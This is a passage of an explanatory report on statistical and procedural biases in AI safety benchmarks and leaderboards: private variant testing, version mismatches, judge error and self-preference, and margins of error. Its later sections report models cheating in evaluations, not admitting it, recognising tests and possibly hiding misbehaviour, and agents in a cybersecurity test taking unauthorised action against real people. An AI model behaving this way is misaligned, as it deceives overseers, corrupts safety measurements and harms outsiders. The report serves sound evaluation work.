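The gain from private testing depends on how much scores vary by chance. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give. For a model that passes 90% of 400 items, it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

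Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants and publishes the highest score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 1.5 points, that makes the published score 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points too high on average.

| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Expected excess, in points |
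|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

Most of the gain from picking the best of several variants comes from the first few attempts. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of, for example, three private variants at a time, but a developer that picked the best of three would still gain more than half as much as one that picked the best of ten. They therefore also want the operator to publish every score.

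The effect can be larger than these figures suggest when a buyer sets a minimum score. If the buyer requires 90% and a model's true score is 88%, the model has about a 9% chance of passing in one attempt. If the vendor tests ten equally good variants, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will pass.

The calculation overstates the gain when variants take the same test, because they tend to fail the same items, so their errors are not independent. It also assumes that all the variants are equally good. If true quality varies among the ten as much as scores vary by chance, the winner will score on average 3.3 points above the group's true average, and about half of that lead will be due to luck. A developer that tests many candidates may therefore release a better model and still publish a score that overstates its quality.

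### The operator's reply and later rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that private testing helps developers find their best models. LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that any provider could submit as many variants as it had capacity to test. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. This is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that always publishes the higher score turns chance differences between copies into a bias in its favour.

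The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage of their paper, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on the spread of scores the researchers chose. This is correct, because the expected gain is proportional to that spread. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead would win about 52% of votes. Most users would never notice that difference, but it could still move a model up a few places where scores are close together.

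LMArena added that the excess disappears as new votes arrive after the release. These votes weren't used to select the model, so they move the score towards its true strength. How fast depends on how the operator treats the old votes. If it adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones and weights them all equally, three-fifths of the excess remains, or about 7 of the 11 points. Counting only the new votes removes the excess at once.

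Whether private testing had been secret was also disputed. A year earlier, software developer Simon Willison (2024) had quoted the operator's rules, which openly allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. The passage he quoted did not mention testing several variants, and LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that this was allowed.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 2026, adds a requirement that developers who want a score before general release confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Developers cannot stop a test of a model that is already public, and Arena keeps a public list of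 retired models.

Arena still lets developers test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. An undated and apparently later version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also allows this. Arena has therefore made its rules clearer but has not adopted the change that Singh and colleagues considered most important, a ban on withdrawing scores.

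These rules may soon matter to buyers concerned about safety. Arena launched an "Alignment Index" on October 8, 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The index uses real sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have completed a task.

### The version tested and the version sold

A buyer may find a model on a leaderboard and then buy a different version with nearly the same name. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick labelled "Experimental" did well on Chatbot Arena. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that this version had been customised to optimise for human preference and that Meta should have made that clearer. LMArena then added the version that the public could download. A developer could do the same on a safety benchmark by submitting a very cautious version and selling a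 more permissive one.

Less obvious mismatches can arise without any intent to mislead. Arena lists Claude Opus 5 separately at "high" and "max" settings, which determine how much the model reasons before it answers. A buyer who pays for the cheaper setting should not rely on the other setting's score. Arena also added DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to its ranking of agents in September 2026 and, five weeks later, added a new version dated October 17. In August, it replaced two image generators' scores, which came from tests through a hosting company, with scores from the models' native services.

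A developer can also update a model after the test, while the old score stays on the leaderboard. School league tables have the same weakness. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter note that parents who compare schools by exam results at 18, adjusted for results at 16, are looking at pupils who started at least three years before their own children will. AI models change much faster than schools, so before relying on a score, a buyer needs the exact version identifier, the test settings and date, and the vendor's commitment to supply that version.

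### Items that one model has already failed

People who build safety tests look for prompts that cause failures. If they find those prompts by testing one model and then use them to compare it with others, they put that model at a disadvantage.

Suppose Models A and B each respond safely to 90% of 1,000 candidate prompts. A benchmark builder runs the prompts on Model A first and keeps only the 100 it fails. Model B fails just 40 of these, because its other 60 failures were on discarded prompts. The builder then adds 300 new prompts, and each model passes 270 of them. If Model A repeats its earlier failures, it passes 270 of the benchmark's 400 prompts (67.5%), while Model B passes 330 (82.5%). The benchmark therefore shows a 15-point gap between two models that were equally safe on the candidate prompts.

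The builder could balance the test by adding 100 prompts that Model B failed. That would be fair to A and B, but it would favour a Model C that was not used to select prompts, such as one from a vendor that joins the comparison later. It is better to select prompts using models outside the comparison, although a newer model from the same developer may share some of their weaknesses. The builder should publish which models it used so that buyers can check for shared developers.

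Vendors can bias a test in their favour by removing items that their model fails. They may have a good reason for each removal, such as an ambiguous question, but they are less likely to look for ambiguity in items that their model passes.

### The results that developers publish

Even when tests are fair, buyers see only published results. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how developers can publish a new model's strong benchmark results and withhold weaker ones. Safety results are especially likely to be missing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but reporting on responsible AI remains sparse. According to AI News, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model in the report's table with results for more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks. Only GPT-5.2 had a result for StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to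 jailbreaks.

An empty cell in a comparison table may mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it ran the test and withheld a bad result. A buyer cannot tell which, and treating the gap as neutral rewards developers that hide bad results. Developers can also choose among the results of a single benchmark, as when they report accuracy on the bias test BBQ but omit its separate bias score.

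*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much missing scores distort a ranking. The study took known scores for 30 models and hid about three-quarters of the scores, either at random or depending on how high they were. Models moved an average of 3.7 places from their positions in the full ranking when the gaps were random, and between 5.0 and 6.6 places when the selection strongly favoured either high or low scores. The simulation shows that the reason scores are missing matters as well as the number missing, but nobody knows how closely it resembles what developers hide.

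Developers also choose which run to report. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search, with many plausible instructions each. Most of the scores that developers had published were above the model's median across those instructions. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" but notes that it need not be deliberate. A developer may simply report the result from the instruction that worked best during development, and that score will still be too high.

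Developers also choose how to obtain rivals' scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download. Developers reran the rival models under the same conditions as their own in only eight reports. In 22, they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, so part of any gap may come from differences in test procedure. Only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation.

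### Remedies and what they cost

A publisher can prevent arbitrary exclusions by fixing its inclusion rules before it sees any results. It might test every model that is publicly available on a certain date and has a minimum number of users, whether or not the developer agrees. New York applied a similar minimum when it named only surgeons with more than 200 operations at one hospital. But the publisher has to pay to test models whose developers don't want to take part, and a minimum number of users excludes small or new suppliers that might be the best choice for some buyers.

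Registration deals with selective reporting of runs. Before testing, the developer records the model version, settings, benchmark and number of runs, much as medical researchers register clinical trials, so any missing result is visible. But someone has to maintain the register, and developers can no longer correct a poor setting halfway through. Registration also can't stop them from running the test privately beforehand if its items are public.

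An evaluator that keeps its test items secret can limit developers' practice runs by refusing to run the test on demand. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list unlimited reruns among 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. They rate its severity at 0.8 out of 1 and estimate that refusing tests on demand makes the problem 70% less likely. Both figures are expert judgements, not measurements. The restriction also makes the benchmark less useful to developers, who want to test each change as they make it.

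Publishing every submitted result, as Singh and colleagues recommend, removes the reward for picking the best. It also discourages developers from submitting early versions, because a bad score would become public before they could fix the fault. Separating practice from the published comparison would avoid most of this discouragement if the evaluator scored only the developer's single final version, on new items or new votes.

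A buyer's best safeguard is to have a third party test the endpoint the buyer will use, with the exact service address, version and settings in the contract. The tester should open an ordinary customer account so that the vendor cannot direct the test to a special version. This addresses both mismatched versions and selective runs, but it requires money and skilled time, and the tester has to repeat it when the model changes. The vendor's servers also receive the test items, so the tester may need new ones next time.

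### Comparing only the models on offer

A buyer with offers from three vendors might object that most of this doesn't affect their decision, because they have to choose the best of those three regardless of which other models a leaderboard left out.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter give this view some support. They cite Raudenbush and Willms, who distinguish comparisons that help people choose an institution from those that try to explain why institutions differ. A student choosing a school wants to know how someone like her would do there and doesn't strictly need to know why. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also prefer direct comparisons between particular institutions to comparisons with the average. On a fixed benchmark, the gap between two models stays the same whatever other models the publisher includes. On Arena the objection is weaker, because a model's score depends partly on its opponents.

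The objection covers only absent models. Each of the three scores may still come from a different version than the one for sale, or be the best of several runs. If all three vendors picked the best of ten equally good variants, their scores would be inflated by about the same amount. This would have little effect on the comparison, but it could still lift a weak model over a minimum score. If one vendor reports a single run at 91% and another reports the best of ten at 92%, the second model's true score is probably nearer 89.7%, so the first model is probably better. Buyers seldom know how many runs each score was chosen from.

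The offers may also reflect earlier selection. If the buyer invited the three vendors from the top of a public ranking, a better model may be missing because its developer submitted only one entry. The buyer can still choose fairly among the three by testing them itself. A hospital could put the same 200 patient questions to each product through accounts it opened itself, run each product the same number of times, and decide beforehand to count every run.

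## Measurement bias: how testing and marking can favour some models

Measurement bias can make a comparison unfair even if a hospital asks three products the same 200 questions and counts every run. The judge may misread one vendor's style of answer, or the instructions may happen to suit another vendor's product.

An error that affects every model equally does not change their ranking, but it can change which models meet a minimum score. Suppose two models have true scores of 95% and 92%. If a strict judge takes four points off both, they score 91% and 88%, and a buyer who requires 90% would wrongly exclude the second. If the judge takes four points off the first model only, the scores become 91% and 92%. The worse model then ranks first, and a buyer who requires 92% would admit it and exclude the better one.

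### Missed harms and false alarms

A judge can miss an unsafe response or flag a safe one. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. Together they determine the unsafe rate that the evaluator observes:

observed unsafe rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part of the sum is the unsafe responses the judge correctly flags, and the second is the safe responses it flags by mistake. In the following example, Model A tends to explain at length why a request is dangerous, and the judge sometimes misclassifies the explanation as help with the request.

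| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 2% | 4% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Unsafe responses flagged, per 1,000 responses | 18 | 36 |
| Safe responses flagged, per 1,000 responses | 29.4 | 9.6 |
| Observed unsafe rate | 4.7% | 4.6% |

Model A gives half as many unsafe responses as Model B but scores slightly worse. A two-point difference in specificity can cause this reversal because 980 of Model A's 1,000 responses are safe, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than there are real failures. Differences in sensitivity matter much less here. If specificity were 0.99 for both models and the judge caught 90% of A's unsafe responses, it would have to catch fewer than 46% of B's for the order to reverse.

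Builders of safety benchmarks often worry more about missed harms than about false alarms. The MLCommons paper *AILuminate* (2025) describes a set of judges designed to minimise how often unsafe responses pass as safe. This makes sense for catching dangerous models, but a judge that catches more harm by flagging borderline responses will also mark more safe responses as unsafe.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

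true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. For Model A it gives (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 = 0.02, or 2%, the correct figure. But the evaluator has to measure the error rates separately for each model. Using the average specificity of 0.98 for both would give 3.1% for A and 2.9% for B, still in the wrong order. A shared correction can't reverse a ranking if the judge does better than chance, because a higher raw score then always gives a higher corrected score.

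A shared correction can also make a wrong result look more decisive. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared judges' marks with the known answers to biology questions for two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. Correcting each model with its own labelled responses restored the right order, although it exaggerated Gemma's lead to about 14 points. The judge was barely better than chance at marking Gemma's answers, which makes this an extreme case, and the questions did not concern safety.

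When unsafe responses are rare, people can read everything the judge flags. In the example above, they would read 93 responses out of 2,000. Removing the false alarms leaves 18 unsafe responses for Model A and 36 for Model B, so the order is right again. This check doesn't find unsafe responses that the judge missed, so the comparison is fair only if the judge misses about the same share of them for every model.

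### Checking judges against people

To validate a judge, an evaluator has people label a sample of responses without telling them which model wrote each one or how the judge labelled it. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, did this with 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people labelled unsafe and passed 271 of the 314 they labelled safe. Its sensitivity was 0.98 and its specificity 0.86, and its labels matched people's for 91% of the responses.

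That looks good partly because more than a third of the sample was unsafe. If the same judge marked a model with a true unsafe rate of 2%, it would report about 15%, and seven out of eight flags would be false alarms. The researchers argue that they underestimated their safeguard's benefit because their judge is strict. This follows only if the judge raises false alarms equally often with and without the safeguard, and a similar assumption fails in the example of Models A and B.

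Judges do much worse on difficult material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to harmful requests, many of which deliberately tried to defeat a model's safeguards. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. That figure doesn't apply to a whole benchmark, because another automated judge had already flagged every response in the sample, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The differences between models are more worrying for a buyer. On unmodified harmful requests, the same judge was right about 45% of one model's responses and up to 58% of another's.

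Judges also err in different directions. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, compared several judges' marks with human labels. One judge missed violations about 5 to 20 times as often as it wrongly flagged acceptable responses, depending on its instructions. Another had more false alarms than missed violations. One judge's safety filter stopped it from marking many of the worst responses. If the evaluator leaves those responses out, the models that wrote them will look safer than they are.

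A model's safety score can change substantially when only the judge model's instructions change. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had one judge model apply them to six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Because the rates changed by such different amounts, several models in the middle of the ranking changed places, though the least safe model stayed last under every version.

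Copyright requests caused most of the instability. Their harmful rate varied by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other subject. They also fit least well with the rest of HarmBench. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't identify the most accurate version, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was one of the six models it marked. But a buyer could reasonably ask a publisher to report the range of scores under several wordings.

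A good record elsewhere doesn't guarantee that a judge suits a particular benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked judges by their agreement with reference labels on three general test sets, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all of them. But on *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people least of the three judges used. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Combining the three judges gave a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.81 calculated from the *SARSteer* figures.

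Replacing human labels with a comparison between LLM judges is risky. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), six widely used models often gave conflicting marks to the same responses, and the amount of disagreement depended on the safety criterion. Such conflicts show that at least one judge is wrong, but judges can also be wrong when they agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some types of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly mistaken.

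Human labels can be biased too. Yu and colleagues warn that the choice of annotators can favour some groups' views of what is harmful without anyone noticing. The sample also has to be large enough to detect small differences in specificity. With 200 safe responses from each model, the standard error of the difference between specificities of 0.97 and 0.99 is about 1.4 points, so the evaluator could easily miss the two-point gap that reversed the order of Models A and B. With 1,000 from each, the standard error falls to 0.6 points. Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when the judge performs poorly or unevenly.

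### Judges from the same family

Many judges are commercial models, so a vendor's product may mark its own responses or those of another model from the same family. A judge that ranks its own family first isn't necessarily biased, because those models may have given the best answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. It used four families of open models, each of which judged all four families' answers in pairs. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave the same answers 54.4%. For Yi, a weaker family, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both families therefore gained 7.6 percentage points from a judge in their own family. Comparing only how each judge rated its own family and its rivals would have suggested a strong bias in Qwen and none in Yi.

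All four model families gained 3.4 to 8.4 points from judges in their own family, and the result held when the researchers accounted for human ratings of the answers. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. The study used general chat prompts, and newer generations have since replaced its models.

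AI models used as judges can favour their own work even when the marking criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges criteria that a computer could verify, such as whether a program passes a test. GPT-5 marked 97% of the coding criteria correctly, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass a failed program that it had written as one written by an unrelated model. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, favouritism moved scores by up to ten points. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

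Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which also used medical answers. However, some judges show no favouritism, and some are biased against their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In the medical test by Pombal and colleagues, two Llama 4 models marked themselves more harshly than they marked others.

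Safety benchmarks provide weaker evidence that judge models favour their own families. *CAREBench* found no strong pattern of this. *MHSafeEval* (2026), on mental health, also found none, but its two judges agreed at close to chance level on five of the eight models, so a modest bias could have gone unnoticed. A publisher can check for this bias by having judges from several families mark the same responses. If the ranking of two vendors depends on which judge is used, people should decide the disputed cases.

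### The conditions of the test

A comparison can be unfair even if every response is marked correctly, because the scores depend on which responses the test elicits. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how readily models tell people what they want to hear. Answer format also affects results, as the comparison of multiple-choice and free-response benchmarks showed. Giving every model the same prompts does not necessarily make the test fair, since a prompt written while testing one vendor's model may suit that model best.

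Two models that look equally safe when each item is tried once can score differently when the evaluator tries each item several times. For example, two models might each give an unsafe response 2% of the time, but one has a 2% chance of failing on every item, while the other always fails the same 2% of items and no others. If the evaluator tries each item ten times and counts any unsafe response as a failure, the first model fails about 18% of the items and the second still fails 2%. A buyer whose customers often rephrase a refused question needs to know about this difference. The result also depends on how much randomness the evaluator allows in the output.

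The scores of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also depend on their tools and on how long they are allowed to work. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes both the measured capability of agents and how fast the leading models seem to be improving. A safety test that stops an agent after ten steps misses any harm the agent would have done later. A low limit could therefore give a slow model a better safety score than a safer model that works faster.

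The right filter setting depends on what the score is for. In some tests of hacking ability, AISI switches off the developers' filters and allows internet access to find out what the underlying model can do. AISI notes that the public does not get the models in this form. A buyer wants the filters set as they will be in the purchased product. The question of which setting to use also arises for Microsoft's leaderboard.

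### Three scores from one set of runs

A striking recent example of how a scoring rule can change a result concerns capability, not safety. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) also covers METR's attempt.

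The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
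| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest of three figures puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of Opus. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the number of disputed attempts depends partly on the test.

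Leaving out the disputed attempts was not a neutral compromise, because it removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Publishers of safety benchmarks face the same choice whenever a response is cut off, a filter returns an error or a judge produces an unreadable mark. Zhang excluded the 4.6% of marks that a program could not read, then checked that other ways of handling them led to similar conclusions. A publisher should choose its rule for these cases before testing and report how much the ranking changes under the alternatives.

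### Cheating in evaluations

Other models also try to cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol does. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it examined did so in some of AISI's cybersecurity tests. The tests limited what the model was allowed to do, and AISI counted any step outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that the study covered five models, with 475 runs each.

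ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. An evaluator that failed to notice successful cheating would therefore inflate some vendors' capability scores more than others'. To prevent this, AISI manually reviews the records of its published capability tests, and it knows of no cheating that has inflated those results.

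To count attempts across so many runs, AISI used a language model as a monitor and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. Like any judge, the monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums. AISI also did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor had less text to check for those models. Asking the models themselves could not replace the monitor, because they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

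An AI agent's attempt to cheat on a test gives buyers evidence about its safety, because an agent that ignores the limits of a test may also ignore limits on refunds or customer records. The cheating could lower the model's safety score if anyone notices it, but otherwise it could raise the capability score.

### Items that a model has already seen

A model can score well because its developer trained it on the test items, a problem known as contamination. This can happen by accident. Yu and colleagues point out that developers train models on ever more of the internet, which may include test items meant to be new to the model.

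Contamination favours models whose training data included more of a benchmark's items. Suppose Model A would refuse 88% of new harmful requests and Model B 90%. If A's training data included 120 of a benchmark's 400 items, and A now refuses all of those and 88% of the rest, it will score 91.6% and overtake B. Models released after a benchmark became public have had more opportunity to learn its items, so a newer model may appear safer than its predecessor without having improved.

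An evaluator can look for contamination by writing new items of similar difficulty and comparing models' scores on the new and old items. If A's score falls from 91.6% to 88% while B's stays at 90%, exposure to the old items probably raised A's earlier score. The comparison is convincing only if the new items are as hard as the old ones, which the evaluator can check by giving both sets to models that predate the benchmark.

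### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Systems Now Hide Dangerous Capabilities During Testing* (2026), some models can tell evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. This alone doesn't prove that the test made the model behave better, but it makes that possibility harder to rule out.

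How much test recognition distorts a score depends on how often a model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% otherwise will score 95.4% if it recognises 60% of the items. It would rank ahead of a model that refuses 94% whether or not it recognises a test, even though it refuses fewer harmful requests in ordinary use. New items won't correct this if they still look like test items.

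A good result becomes harder to interpret as models get better at avoiding detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to hide it. METR thinks an outside evaluator can't determine whether this has happened just by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

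### Private items, rotation and realistic tests

Keeping test items private prevents developers from training on them, at least until the first test sends them to the vendor's servers. It does not correct for a judge that marks models unevenly or a time limit that is unsuitable. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the items cover the right harms, so a publisher that does this should let an independent reviewer read the items and publish the judge's error rates itself.

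Replacing test items regularly, known as rotation, limits how long a leak can distort results, but it makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. If last year's model scored 91% and this year's scores 93%, the new items may be easier. To make scores comparable, the evaluator can rerun the older model on the new items, if the vendor still offers it, or keep a small hidden set of items the same in every round.

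Realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. An evaluator can base items on real customers' messages, with personal details removed, and place them in ordinary conversations with working tools. But the clues are hard to eliminate. AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was, yet the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

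Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI later disclosed that in a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026, with internet access on and filters off, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An energy supplier testing how an agent handles refunds should give it invented accounts and a copy of the payment system, even if that makes the test easier for the agent to recognise.

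After the purchase, the supplier can compare the test results with the agent's behaviour in real conversations, where there is no test to recognise. The supplier will probably need an automated judge to read them all, and that judge needs checking too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and found that it detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no correction formula can recover the true failure rate from zero flags. The supplier's staff should therefore read a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

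## Statistical reliability: whether differences exceed chance

An unbiased test can still rank two models in the wrong order by chance. If an evaluator repeated it with new items of the same kind, every score would move a little and a narrow lead might disappear. Before acting on a gap, a buyer needs to know how big a gap chance alone could produce.

Chance affects a safety score in four main ways:

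- A benchmark's 400 items are a sample of the requests its builder could have written, and a different 400 might suit a different model.
- Most models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next.
- The evaluator uses one of many reasonable wordings for the instructions.
- The judge may mark the same response differently on another occasion or under different marking instructions.

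The margin of error includes variation due to wording and choice of judge only if the evaluator tries several wordings and judges and measures how much the scores vary.

### The standard error of a score

For the share of items passed, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share passed and n is the number of independent items. In about 95% of tests, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true score.

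Suppose Model A passes 92% of 400 items and Model B passes 90%. Their standard errors are 1.4 and 1.5 points. If the models were tested on separate sets of items, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.0 points, the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead would then run from −2 to +6 points, so the result is compatible with B being the safer model. Even if A really is two points better, a repeat of the test would put B ahead about one time in six.

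With about 1,570 items per model, an observed gap of two points would be just large enough to be statistically significant. But a true gap of two points will produce a smaller observed gap about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, an evaluator would need about 3,200 items per model.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 harmful requests, each in four versions: plain, as role-play, in translation and in code. A model that refuses one version will often refuse the other three, so the 400 items contain less information than 400 separate requests. For groups of equal size, the standard error grows by a factor of

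√(1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of items in a group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With four versions and a correlation of 0.5, a standard error of 1.5 points becomes 2.4. If each model always treated all four versions alike, it would be 3.0, the same as for a test with 100 items.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on real benchmarks using models from Anthropic, where he worked. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error of its score, from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, with about three questions per passage, the standard error rose by only a tenth.

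### Comparing models on the same items

A comparison is usually more precise if both models take the same items, because a batch that happens to be hard lowers both scores. Only the items on which the models differ then affect the gap. If A alone passes b items and B alone passes c, the standard error of A's lead is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here are two ways in which A could pass 368 of 400 items and B could pass 360:

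| | Models often differ | Models seldom differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 350 | 359 |
| Only A passes | 18 | 9 |
| Only B passes | 10 | 1 |
| Both fail | 22 | 31 |
| A's lead | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.6 to 4.6 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

The scores are identical in both cases, but only the second result is hard to explain by chance. In that case, the models disagree on ten items and A does better on nine of them. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, only about 2% of the time. A buyer can make this calculation only if the publisher releases the results for each item.

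Miller recommends paired comparisons because even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions. He uses two fictional models to show why the margin of error matters. One leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test and trails by about three points on tests of programming and of multilingual mathematics. Only the mathematics difference is statistically significant, though a reader who ignored the margin of error would conclude that this model was worse on two of the three tests.

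Miller also gives a formula for choosing the number of questions in advance. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, a paired test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. He therefore suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark.

### What repeated runs can fix

Running each item several times reduces the variation that comes from the model's random choice of words. It does nothing about the choice of items. In Miller's notation, simplified, the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) is

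(variance between items + variance within items / K) / n

where K is the number of runs per item. In one of his examples, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but even unlimited runs could cut it by only two-thirds.

Running a test more times gives a more precise score if the model's failures are random, but if the model always fails the same items, the evaluator can learn more only from new items. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's February 2026 publication AI 800-3 on statistical models for AI evaluation, describes a group of models that averaged about 83% on both a set of table puzzles and a set of logic problems. The models were more consistent on repeated attempts at the same table puzzle than at the same logic problem, but their performance varied more from one puzzle to another.

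Repeated answers to the same prompt are related, so evaluators should not treat ten runs of 400 items as 4,000 independent results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which used the safety test SafetyBench and the bias test BBQ, accounts for this by including a separate term for each prompt in its statistical model.

Setting a model's randomness to zero makes runs agree, but Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. A model that answers a dangerous request 40% of the time may always refuse it with the randomness removed, which hides the risk from a buyer whose users will run the model with randomness on. Removing randomness can also make the overall score less precise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly varies across items and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Removing the randomness rounds each chance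 to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between items.

Buyers of agents may care more about repeated success than about the average success rate. An agent that handles a type of refund correctly 98% of the time will get through 60 of them without an error only about 30% of the time. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) tested how well evaluators can predict such streaks from a few attempts. With ten attempts per task, the plain estimate of the chance of success in all 60 was off by 12 points on average. A statistical model that pooled information across tasks reduced the error to about five points.

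### The reliability of a ranking

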